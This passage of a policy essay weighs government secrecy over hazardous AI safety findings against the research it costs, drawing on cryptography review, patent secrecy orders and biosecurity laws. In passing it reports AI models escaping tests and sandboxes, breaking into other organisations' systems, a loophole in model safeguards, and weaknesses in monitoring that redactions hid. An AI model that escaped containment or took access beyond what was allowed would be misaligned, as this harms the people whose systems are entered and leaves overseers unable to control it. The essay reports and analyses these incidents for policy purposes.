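Secrecy is most useful when someone is already working on a repair and can finish it in weeks, and when few other people could find the same thing. The faulty filter meets the first condition, and so might a software flaw if its maintainers can deliver the fix to users as soon as it becomes public. The second condition is more likely to hold for a finding that depends on an unreleased model or rare expertise than for one about a chatbot anyone can use.

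The secret also has to stay with the few people who need it. Under the first column's assumptions, even one theft a year on average would cut the chance that it lasts 90 days from 61 to 48 per cent. Secrecy also helps only if the withheld information is the main thing the attacker lacks. Keeping a bomb design from someone with no plutonium achieves little, as the Nth Country Experiment suggests. An attack might be prevented by withholding a hacking method from someone with a computer, but many such people might find the method on their own.

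An elicitation method that works on open-weight models meets few of these conditions, because nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. If others would discover the method at a combined rate of two discoveries a year, there is an even chance that someone else will find it within about four months. That delay helps if defenders use it, for example if hospitals install overdue updates or DNA synthesis companies improve their customer checks. Otherwise, withholding the method only postpones the harm, although a few months' delay may still be worthwhile for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

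## Whether government reviewers can judge findings well, quickly and accountably

Someone has to decide which findings justify a few months' delay. In the early 1980s, American cryptographers gave the NSA part of that job by agreeing to show it their papers before publication. The arrangement grew out of a dispute and is the closest precedent for state review of AI safety papers.

### Secrecy orders and a blocked grant

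When Diffie and Hellman published their new kind of cryptography in 1976, the NSA acknowledged that they had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, who turned out to be an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers and warned that such publications might break export laws.

In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to two patent applicants. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, for one on a cheap voice scrambler. The orders made it a crime for them to discuss their own inventions. Davida's university protested and the press took up both cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in the autumn. Admiral Bobby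 Inman, the NSA's director, reportedly conceded later that Davida's order had been a mistake, because the material was already in the open literature.

The next dispute was over research that had not yet been done. Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, had applied to the National Science Foundation for grants. According to the National Academies, Inman wrote to the foundation in July and August 1980 that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. He proposed that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* recounts that the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Until then, mathematicians had been free of government controls, unlike physicists and biologists.

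The NSA had a serious worry that foreign governments might adopt better codes after reading American cryptography papers. Naming the codes it feared losing the ability to read would have prompted those governments to change them, so nobody outside the agency could check its predictions. The public can see the benefits of open cryptography, but any intelligence that the United States lost remains secret.

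### Voluntary review and how it faded

At Inman's urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members came mainly from mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel took part. The group considered asking Congress for a compulsory system, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary one. Davida, who was a member, dissented.

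Under the plan, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA while also circulating it in the usual way. The agency would reply promptly, mark any passages it wanted changed and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If the two sides disagreed, a five-member committee could advise them, with three of its members chosen by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish against the advice of both the agency and the committee.

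By most accounts the NSA objected to only a handful of papers, and authors usually complied. Supporters of review can take this as evidence that officials show restraint when they have to persuade. But it is weak evidence of how well the reviewers judged, because authors who expected trouble didn't have to submit and the committee's advice wasn't binding. A fair test would also need a public record of what the agency asked authors to cut and whether the cuts turned out to matter.

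In a January 1982 speech that Corson later quoted, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, described an inevitable tension between scientists' wish to publish and the government's need to protect information. He defended the arrangement partly by predicting that if scientists refused voluntary limits, public anger over technology lost to the Soviet Union would bring stricter laws. Congress never passed such a law for cryptography.

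No law or journal policy obliged authors to submit, and the scheme weakened as the field grew. Cryptographers founded open conferences, and many of the new researchers lived outside the United States. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, who worked for Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption software, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. A copy had already gone to outside reviewers, one of whom passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that publication clauses in research contracts and NSA review of conference material had provoked conflict with academics. In the 1990s the government relied mainly on export controls, which led to the Bernstein case.

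In 1981 a few professional societies could plausibly speak for most American cryptographers, but no society could speak for everyone who tests AI models, many of whom work for companies, work alone or live in other countries.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

The orders against Davida and Nicolai came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force and is the longest-running American system for reviewing private technical work.

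The Patent Office screens applications, and if disclosing one might harm national security, it shows the application to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the patent commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The order does not need a judge's approval. It lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it a year at a time for as long as it decides the national interest requires. Anyone who breaks an order risks two years in prison, a fine of $10,000 and the loss of the patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation.

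In the early 2020s, a little over 6,000 secrecy orders were in force, and officials were adding roughly 100 a year. Most covered inventions in which the government had a stake, often because it had paid for the work. Orders against private inventors with no government tie, which officials call "John Doe" orders, usually numbered a few dozen a year at most.

Those totals allow a rough check on the annual renewals. If the number of orders in force is steady, the average order lasts for that number divided by the number of new orders each year, which here is 6,000 ÷ 100, or 60 years. The true average may be lower, because the total has been rising and the number of new orders varies, but it must still be decades. Few inventions stay militarily sensitive for that long, so officials who really reconsidered each order every year would probably have lifted more of them. A renewal requirement achieves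 little if the official who renews the order is the one who wanted it and renewing takes less effort than lifting.

Reviewers may know little about what is already public. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. The three Israeli scientists who invented it, including Adi Shamir, had already lectured about it. The government withdrew the order within days of their protests.

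The Act would rarely apply to AI safety researchers, because few of them seek patents. But a company that applied to patent an automatic method for getting past safety filters might receive an order.

### One agency that writes the test and marks it

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a larger role in AI than it had in academic cryptography because, on the usual reading, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it. FAS's main objection is that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Outsiders could not tell a benchmark that wrongly rated a model as harmless from one that worked.

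As a remedy, FAS proposes that the Pentagon designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. FAS names four suitable centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the companies whose models they would assess.

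This would protect assessors from the AI companies much better than from the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as contractor-run bodies that depend on federal support and must keep a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsoring agency. They are supposed to give objective advice, and often do. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department and sponsors one of the four centres on the list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre sponsored by the NSA would find it awkward to report that the NSA's test was badly designed.

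A centre with a different sponsor would be more convincing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed one for the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. Officials could also ask two centres to assess the same model without seeing each other's work, as scientific journals do with referees. If the centres disagreed, the agency would at least know that the answer was uncertain.

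### Who would do the reviewing

Good rules also need people to apply them, and the civilian agencies have been losing staff. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, adds that officials forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career staff and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. It also reports that CISA had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. The NSA avoided deep cuts but lost leaders in what the institute calls a political purge. The Treasury, which shares responsibility for the classified tests, knows banking security well but has much less experience with AI.

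Losing a third of its reviewers can lengthen an office's review times by much more than a third. Suppose an office can examine 30 findings a month and receives 18, at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, a finding spends an average of 1/(30 − 18) of a month there, or about two and a half days. If the office loses a third of its capacity, the average rises to 1/(20 − 18) of a month, or 15 days. If submissions then increase to 21 a month, the backlog keeps growing. An agency needs spare capacity to meet its deadlines when a new model produces a burst of findings.

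CAISSI, formerly CAISI, has had no permanent leader since July, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which is a modest sign that developers value a competent tester.

Its independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination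 problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

The official's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Several agencies share the work under the executive order, and a tester is of little use if nobody consults it. Some people also expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Nobody has produced an example of an altered result, but the centre no longer publishes enough for outsiders to notice one. Cairncross was also among the officials who told it in June to stop publishing, so he would now supervise the people whose findings he helped to withhold.

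### The June 2026 directive

The government's handling of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best recent example of officials acting on a hazardous finding. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Safeguards are meant to stop customers from using that ability to attack other people's systems.

According to the Brennan Center, another company apparently warned the Commerce Department that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in those safeguards. On Friday 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the ban covered the company's own foreign staff. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed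 in a later lawsuit, alleges that the bureau had never used this authority to control access to an AI model, and that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company shut off both models for everyone, possibly because it couldn't easily check the nationalities of customers around the world in that time.

Officials later restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners but didn't disclose their names or qualifications. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

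In the government's favour, the danger it described was specific. A model that finds flaws in hospital and payment network software is dangerous if misused, and a known way round its safeguards makes misuse much easier. The classified testing process didn't exist yet, and its 60-day deadline was seven weeks away. Officials already had export control powers and could use them the same day. If they had waited for a careful public procedure, attackers might have found the loophole before it finished.

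Critics object to how the government decided. The Brennan Center notes that the department acted outside the testing system the president had ordered ten days earlier, in which Commerce has only a consultative role. It also considers the stated national security concerns vague. Some people suspected the department was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but the administration's allies denied this. The tip is a further difficulty because a company that reports a rival's weakness may be acting responsibly and may also gain customers if officials react strongly.

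The directive shows that officials can act on a finding within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge one. They cut off every customer, including defenders who used the models to find and repair flaws, and the public had no way to compare the harm prevented with the protection lost. A Commerce order limited to the dangerous capability, with a day's notice and a written account of the loophole for Anthropic's engineers, might have worked better. Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

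### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, has tried to make the administration disclose how its new review works. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. On 7 August the group asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the companies involved and the framework's legal basis, as well as the terms, participants and legal basis of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) argues that the public can't otherwise tell whether officials are choosing winners on proper grounds. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

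The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 working days because of limited resources. The office probably was short of resources. Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, even though it processed 110 and received only 13. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month. It argued that new models were passing through the review every few weeks and that each would be on sale before anyone could examine the rules.

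The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide:

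| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (privileged documents) |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, offered as the record of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

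The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. A list of organisations that hold an unreleased hacking model would help thieves find it. The government also says that officials derived the names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies largely proposed their own customers as partners.

The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to information that an official has properly classified, yet in August a White House official had called the framework unclassified, and the administration had described its contents to a group of company representatives. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it, but a senior official must then take part in the decision on each document. The government's letter cites "grave damage to national security", which doesn't exactly match any of the three standard classification levels.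 Exemption 5 covers legal advice and drafts, but courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide a final policy they are applying.

According to the index, officials began sending companies the names of approved partners on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. They were therefore deciding who could have the most capable models before the rules were complete.

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two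 dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

### What a competent and checkable review would need

Each hazardous finding needs reviewers who understand its subject. The NSA's staff could judge a hacking method, but the invented laboratory's trial would also need a biologist to assess the dangerous step, a statistician to check the volunteers' results and someone who knows how to get the most out of a model. No agency has all of these people available. A standing pool of outside assessors with clearances, drawn from universities, companies and the national laboratories, could supply them at short notice. Assessors would have to declare any tie to the developer or its competitors, and would need a guarantee that no agency could withdraw their clearances because it disliked a report.

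Outsiders can work quickly if they have the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they published a reconstruction based on about 1,300 transcripts on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Their investigation took about six weeks, which is fast enough for most research papers but slow for a finding about a filter that attackers are already getting past.

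Review deadlines should depend on what the author wants to publish, but their length matters less than what happens when the office misses one. If the office can take as long as it likes, understaffing hurts only researchers, and the government has little reason to hire more reviewers. If the author may publish when the period ends, the government bears the consequences of its own delay. Thirty days might be enough for an ordinary manuscript, with a single extension that a senior official has to justify in writing. For a finding that could contribute to mass deaths, automatic release after a missed deadline would be reckless, so the office should have to ask a court for more time instead.

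An author also needs to be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Within the classification system, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears disputes over whether agencies should release old documents, and it has released at least part of most of the documents it has decided on. This shows that agencies regularly withhold information that officials from other agencies, with the same access, think they could release. It doesn't show that most classification is wrong, because people tend to appeal the decisions that look weakest. Appeals to the panel can take years, which is far too long for an AI finding. A small panel of cleared scientists and a judge, hearing both sides within two weeks, would be more useful. The bird flu board's reversal suggests that such a hearing can change the outcome.

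Reviewers should also give the author their reasons, at least in outline. A researcher who knows that a single paragraph is the problem can often rewrite it, and the NSA's promise to explain its objections to cryptographers was one of the better features of the 1981 scheme. Sometimes the reason is secret, for example because it rests on an intercepted message. A cleared advocate could then argue the author's side without telling the author everything. This is a compromise, and some authors would understandably refuse to trust an advocate they couldn't question.

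Each decision to withhold a finding should also have an end date. Yearly renewals can become a formality, as they have under the Invention Secrecy Act, so the review office should have to release a finding unless a different official gives a new reason to withhold it. A limit of about a year, renewable only by the appeal panel, would at least force someone to reconsider findings with no natural end date, such as elicitation methods.

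Regular release would make it possible to measure how well the reviewers judge. For every finding they withhold, they could record the chance that someone outside will publish the same thing within a year. If they put that chance at 10 per cent for each of 50 findings, about five should appear elsewhere. If 20 do, the reviewers are badly overestimating what secrecy achieves. The office could publish those totals, along with the number of papers it received, changed and delayed, without revealing any finding. The opposite mistake, letting a dangerous paper through, would be harder to measure. Intelligence agencies might sometimes know that attackers had used such a paper, so the assessors would need to hear from them too.

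## What secrecy costs safety research

A review office can't count the research that other people would have done after reading the papers it held back. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of loss for wartime inventions and research on dangerous germs.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one application in 25, covering radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all of them at once. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Gross used that release to estimate the harm the secrecy had done.

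Gross compared secret patents with one another rather than with open ones, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. Most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so earlier inventions had stayed secret longer, typically for years if they dated from 1940 and only months if they dated from 1945. Gross measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier one, and left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the war.

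The effect on citations appeared among firms that had no research contract with the government's wartime science office. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had examined and left open. Their secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect if officials had chosen the better inventions. The difference is about 13 points, and the estimates for the years between rise fairly steadily. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later patents showed no such gap, so Gross thinks secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

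Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to government contractors' patents. This may be because contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers and other trusted people. If so, the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to share hazardous findings through a secure channel. But contractors differed from other firms in other ways, such as having a government customer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

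Some firms left the affected fields. Gross estimates that going from almost no secrecy to complete secrecy in a field cut a firm's chance of patenting there in 1946–50 by 27 percentage points. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, it fell by 67 points, and part of the effect lasted until 1960. These firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this, because large firms can rely on trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting changed less.

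The secrecy orders kept technology from public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became common in books and other patents only after the orders ended. Almost none of them appeared in the Du Pont chemical company's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, whereas about one in ten comparable words from open patents did. Gross can't say what secrecy cost the economy as a whole, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

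The study is good evidence that even a few years of secrecy can interrupt work that would have built on a result, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would be in AI. Unlike a patent, which describes something others may want to build, a hazardous finding describes something they need to prevent, and citations don't show how many accidents or attacks a secret patent might have helped someone avoid. AI also changes much faster than the chemical industry, so an interruption of three or four years matters more. The finding that firms retreated may apply most directly to AI, because a small laboratory that can't publish has little to show its funders and good reason to next choose a subject less likely to be restricted.

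### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores were mailed to American offices, and five people died. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act. Laboratories holding listed dangerous germs or toxins had to register, secure their premises and have their staff pass government background checks. The rules restricted who could handle these materials but did not make research results secret.

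Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted American papers, authors and collaborations on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover. The most striking change was in how many papers the same money produced. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, gives the figures:

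| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

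Even those adjusted figures probably overstate how much the laws hindered research. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research or the price of animals and high-containment experiments. The government was also rapidly increasing funding for these fields, and new money often pays for buildings and training before it leads to papers. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules in 1996 and is not a neutral critic, but these are fair objections. The data don't fully support The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

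By other measures the fields did well, with more papers, new scientists and more organisations working together. However, authors left regulated research faster than they left *Klebsiella* research. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which over 20 per cent of researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey 93 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these germs.

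In the study, a government added security and a lot of money to a field at the same time. An AI safety programme that moved testers into guarded rooms would resemble this, and might produce more research overall at a higher cost per result. A secrecy rule without new money would raise the cost per result without increasing the amount of research. That cost could also rise by a larger proportion in AI, since an anthrax researcher already needed a specialised laboratory, whereas many AI safety experiments need only a computer and access to a model.

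### How much officials classify without need

People who have run the American classification system say it keeps far too much secret. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classified information was overclassified. William Leonard, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought the share might be higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

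None of the three drew a random sample, and their estimates are more than twenty years old. But they had seen a great deal of classified material and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If Haave's estimate of half applied to the 49 million derivative classification decisions that agencies made in 2017, about 24 million would have been unnecessary. The number of needless secrets would be much smaller, because staff mark the same fact as classified each time they repeat it in a new document.

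Declassifying information also takes more work than classifying it. In December 2009 President Obama gave the National Archives four years to deal with a backlog of more than 400 million pages. The records were old enough for automatic declassification, but agencies had not finished checking them.

The wartime patent orders show one way such backlogs start. Reviewers from four agencies examined the applications, and the Patent Office issued a secrecy order as soon as any one of them recommended it. Lifting an order early required all four to agree, which could take two to six months. Gross quotes an official who wrote in 1945 that reviewers had a natural tendency to "play it safe". The science office's records list 4,837 secrecy orders and only 311 early releases. But another agency reviewed the 1,700 applications it had wanted secret and lifted nearly all the orders by September 1945. Two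 wartime applications about cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

An AI testing agency would face the same incentives. An official may lose a career for releasing a result that an attacker uses, but will rarely hear a complaint for needlessly withholding one, because the people who needed it don't know it exists. If four agencies take six months to agree to release a chatbot's test results, the company may already have replaced the model, and the warning may reach customers only after they have stopped using it.

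### What other testers lose

Suppose six laboratories test the commercial model in the invented example, and each has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the better elicitation method. On average, about four will miss it and report that the model barely helps untrained people, while about two will find the danger. If the law makes only dangerous results secret, the public will see only the four reassuring papers. Anyone who reads all the published research will conclude that the model is safe, and will be more confident of it than someone who reads one paper.

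This problem is worse than an ordinary loss of information because the missing results all support the same conclusion. An official could reduce it by announcing that classified tests exist and that their results contradict the published ones. But the announcement would hint at the better method, so cautious officials would be tempted to say nothing.

If each trial costs $300,000, the four laboratories will also have wasted $1.2 million reproducing a mistake that the other two could have corrected with a paragraph. Repeating a trial can be useful because the second may catch an error in the first, but only if somebody can compare the results. A laboratory that doesn't know about an earlier trial also can't design its own to check the doubtful parts.

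Secrecy, like redaction, makes results harder to replicate. If a sceptic without clearance guesses at the method and gets a different result, the agency can say the sceptic made a mistake, and nobody without clearance can judge whether that is true. Cleared laboratories could check one another's work, but they would be few, and they would often depend on the same agency for money and models.

Developers need to know about failures to build safeguards against them, and failures often spread through shared suppliers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner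 had built all four tests. Any other developer using that partner would want to know about the mistake at once, as would other companies that build tests.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and the fourth in September. The disclosure described the type of error without giving instructions for breaking into anything, so the case for openness is clear. A classification guide that covered "AI models' unauthorised access to networks" would probably have applied to it anyway, and the other companies would have had to find the fault in their own tests.

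### Researchers without the right passport

Restricting hazardous findings to people with security clearances would exclude many of the researchers best able to respond to them, because American clearances normally go only to citizens and a large share of AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those with foreign degrees will have since become citizens, and the figures cover AI as a whole, so the share in safety research may differ.

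Secrecy would also divide teams. A laboratory whose members can't all read its results has to hold two sets of meetings and keep two sets of files, and the colleague who could spot a mistake may not have access to the work. Anthropic's foreign employees experienced something similar in June 2026, when export controls cut them off from their own company's models.

The germ laws excluded far fewer foreigners. They barred visitors from countries that the United States regards as repeated supporters of terrorism, and everyone else could apply. Even so, Dias and colleagues found that American scientists published less often with foreign ones on anthrax after 2002. The decline was in the work the rules affected least, which did not involve possessing live, dangerous bacteria. Joint papers on Ebola increased. Perhaps researchers became more cautious than the law required, or perhaps new American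 money led those studying anthrax to look for partners at home. Scientists the team interviewed said that their partnerships had survived but that paperwork and limits on sending samples abroad had made them much slower.

Much of the defensive work has to happen abroad, because hospitals and power grids in other countries face the same models. Supporters of secrecy can answer that findings are most likely to reach a hostile government through foreign researchers. That is a serious concern for a few findings, such as a tested method for getting help with a mass-casualty weapon, but a poor reason to exclude foreign researchers from the whole field.

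### What the public version left out

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but keeps fuller versions private. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its October 2026 review is the clearest recent example of how the unpublished parts can change a careful reader's judgment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report of August 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident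 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on monitoring to argue that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known kinds of misalignment, and an appendix describes how the company watches what its models do internally. Even a reader who reasoned correctly from the public version alone would have trusted the monitoring too much.

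Redacting safety research to prevent harm may often remove the bad news about a company's system and leave the good, even when the editor has no wish to flatter the company. A general description of a monitoring system is usually safe to print, while an example of something the system missed could show a reader how to get past it.

Some redactions matter much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that nothing the companies had redacted was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers of the public text alone can't tell whether a redaction is minor or hides the main weakness, but someone who has seen the unredacted version can tell them which it is without revealing the passage.

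Confidential review partly repairs the damage. Jurkovic and colleagues told the public the direction of the error, which was enough to lower a reader's confidence in the monitoring, but they did not give its size, and readers have to trust their account. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company facing a harsher verdict might behave differently. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they saw only what Anthropic had put in its internal report.

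The terms improved within weeks. Anthropic could again redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

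Those redactions left other researchers with little to work with when a fresh interpretation would have been especially useful. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. On a related question, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders trying to settle that disagreement can read the arguments but not most of the evidence.

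Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had found its first three hacking incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that this search had missed a set with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

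### Whether state secrecy would add much

Companies already withhold a great deal of safety research without government involvement. Anthropic's redactions are unusual mainly because METR could describe them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some of its papers about generative AI. Researchers told the newspaper that publishing had become harder when a result might help a competitor or make the company's models look bad. Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety papers such policies have stopped.

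On this view, a secrecy law would mostly cover results that the public was never going to see. This is a good point about tests on unreleased models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can run. The case for such a law may even be stronger, because government rules with written standards, deadlines and appeals could be easier to challenge than a company's private decision.

A company's secrecy binds only its own staff and contractors. An academic with an ordinary subscription can find the same fault and publish it, an employee can resign and describe the problem in general terms, and another developer can test the model and post the results. Independent researchers have repeatedly filled gaps this way, and one of them reported Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox. A law like the Atomic Energy Act would bind all of these people. It would also bind METR, whose reviewers could be prosecuted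 for a sentence that today would lead only to an argument with a company.

Some companies might welcome the classification of faults in their products. The owners of the SILEX enrichment process did not object when the government classified parts of it, and a developer with a faulty product would have more to gain. It could tell customers, journalists and perhaps courts that it was forbidden to discuss the fault. The rule against classifying information to prevent embarrassment would not help much, because a faulty safety filter can be both embarrassing and dangerous.

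A secure channel can also bring out findings that a company would otherwise bury. An official who receives the full result can publish a summary, warn other developers or ask why the company's public account is more favorable than its private one. METR's experience suggests that such scrutiny can change what a company publishes. When METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review, expecting the public version of the report to change in similar ways.

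METR cannot compel anyone, so a government with the same access should be able to do more. Employees could also take findings to the government themselves. California's SB 53 already protects some staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, so a researcher has a lawful place to take a paper that a manager has shelved.

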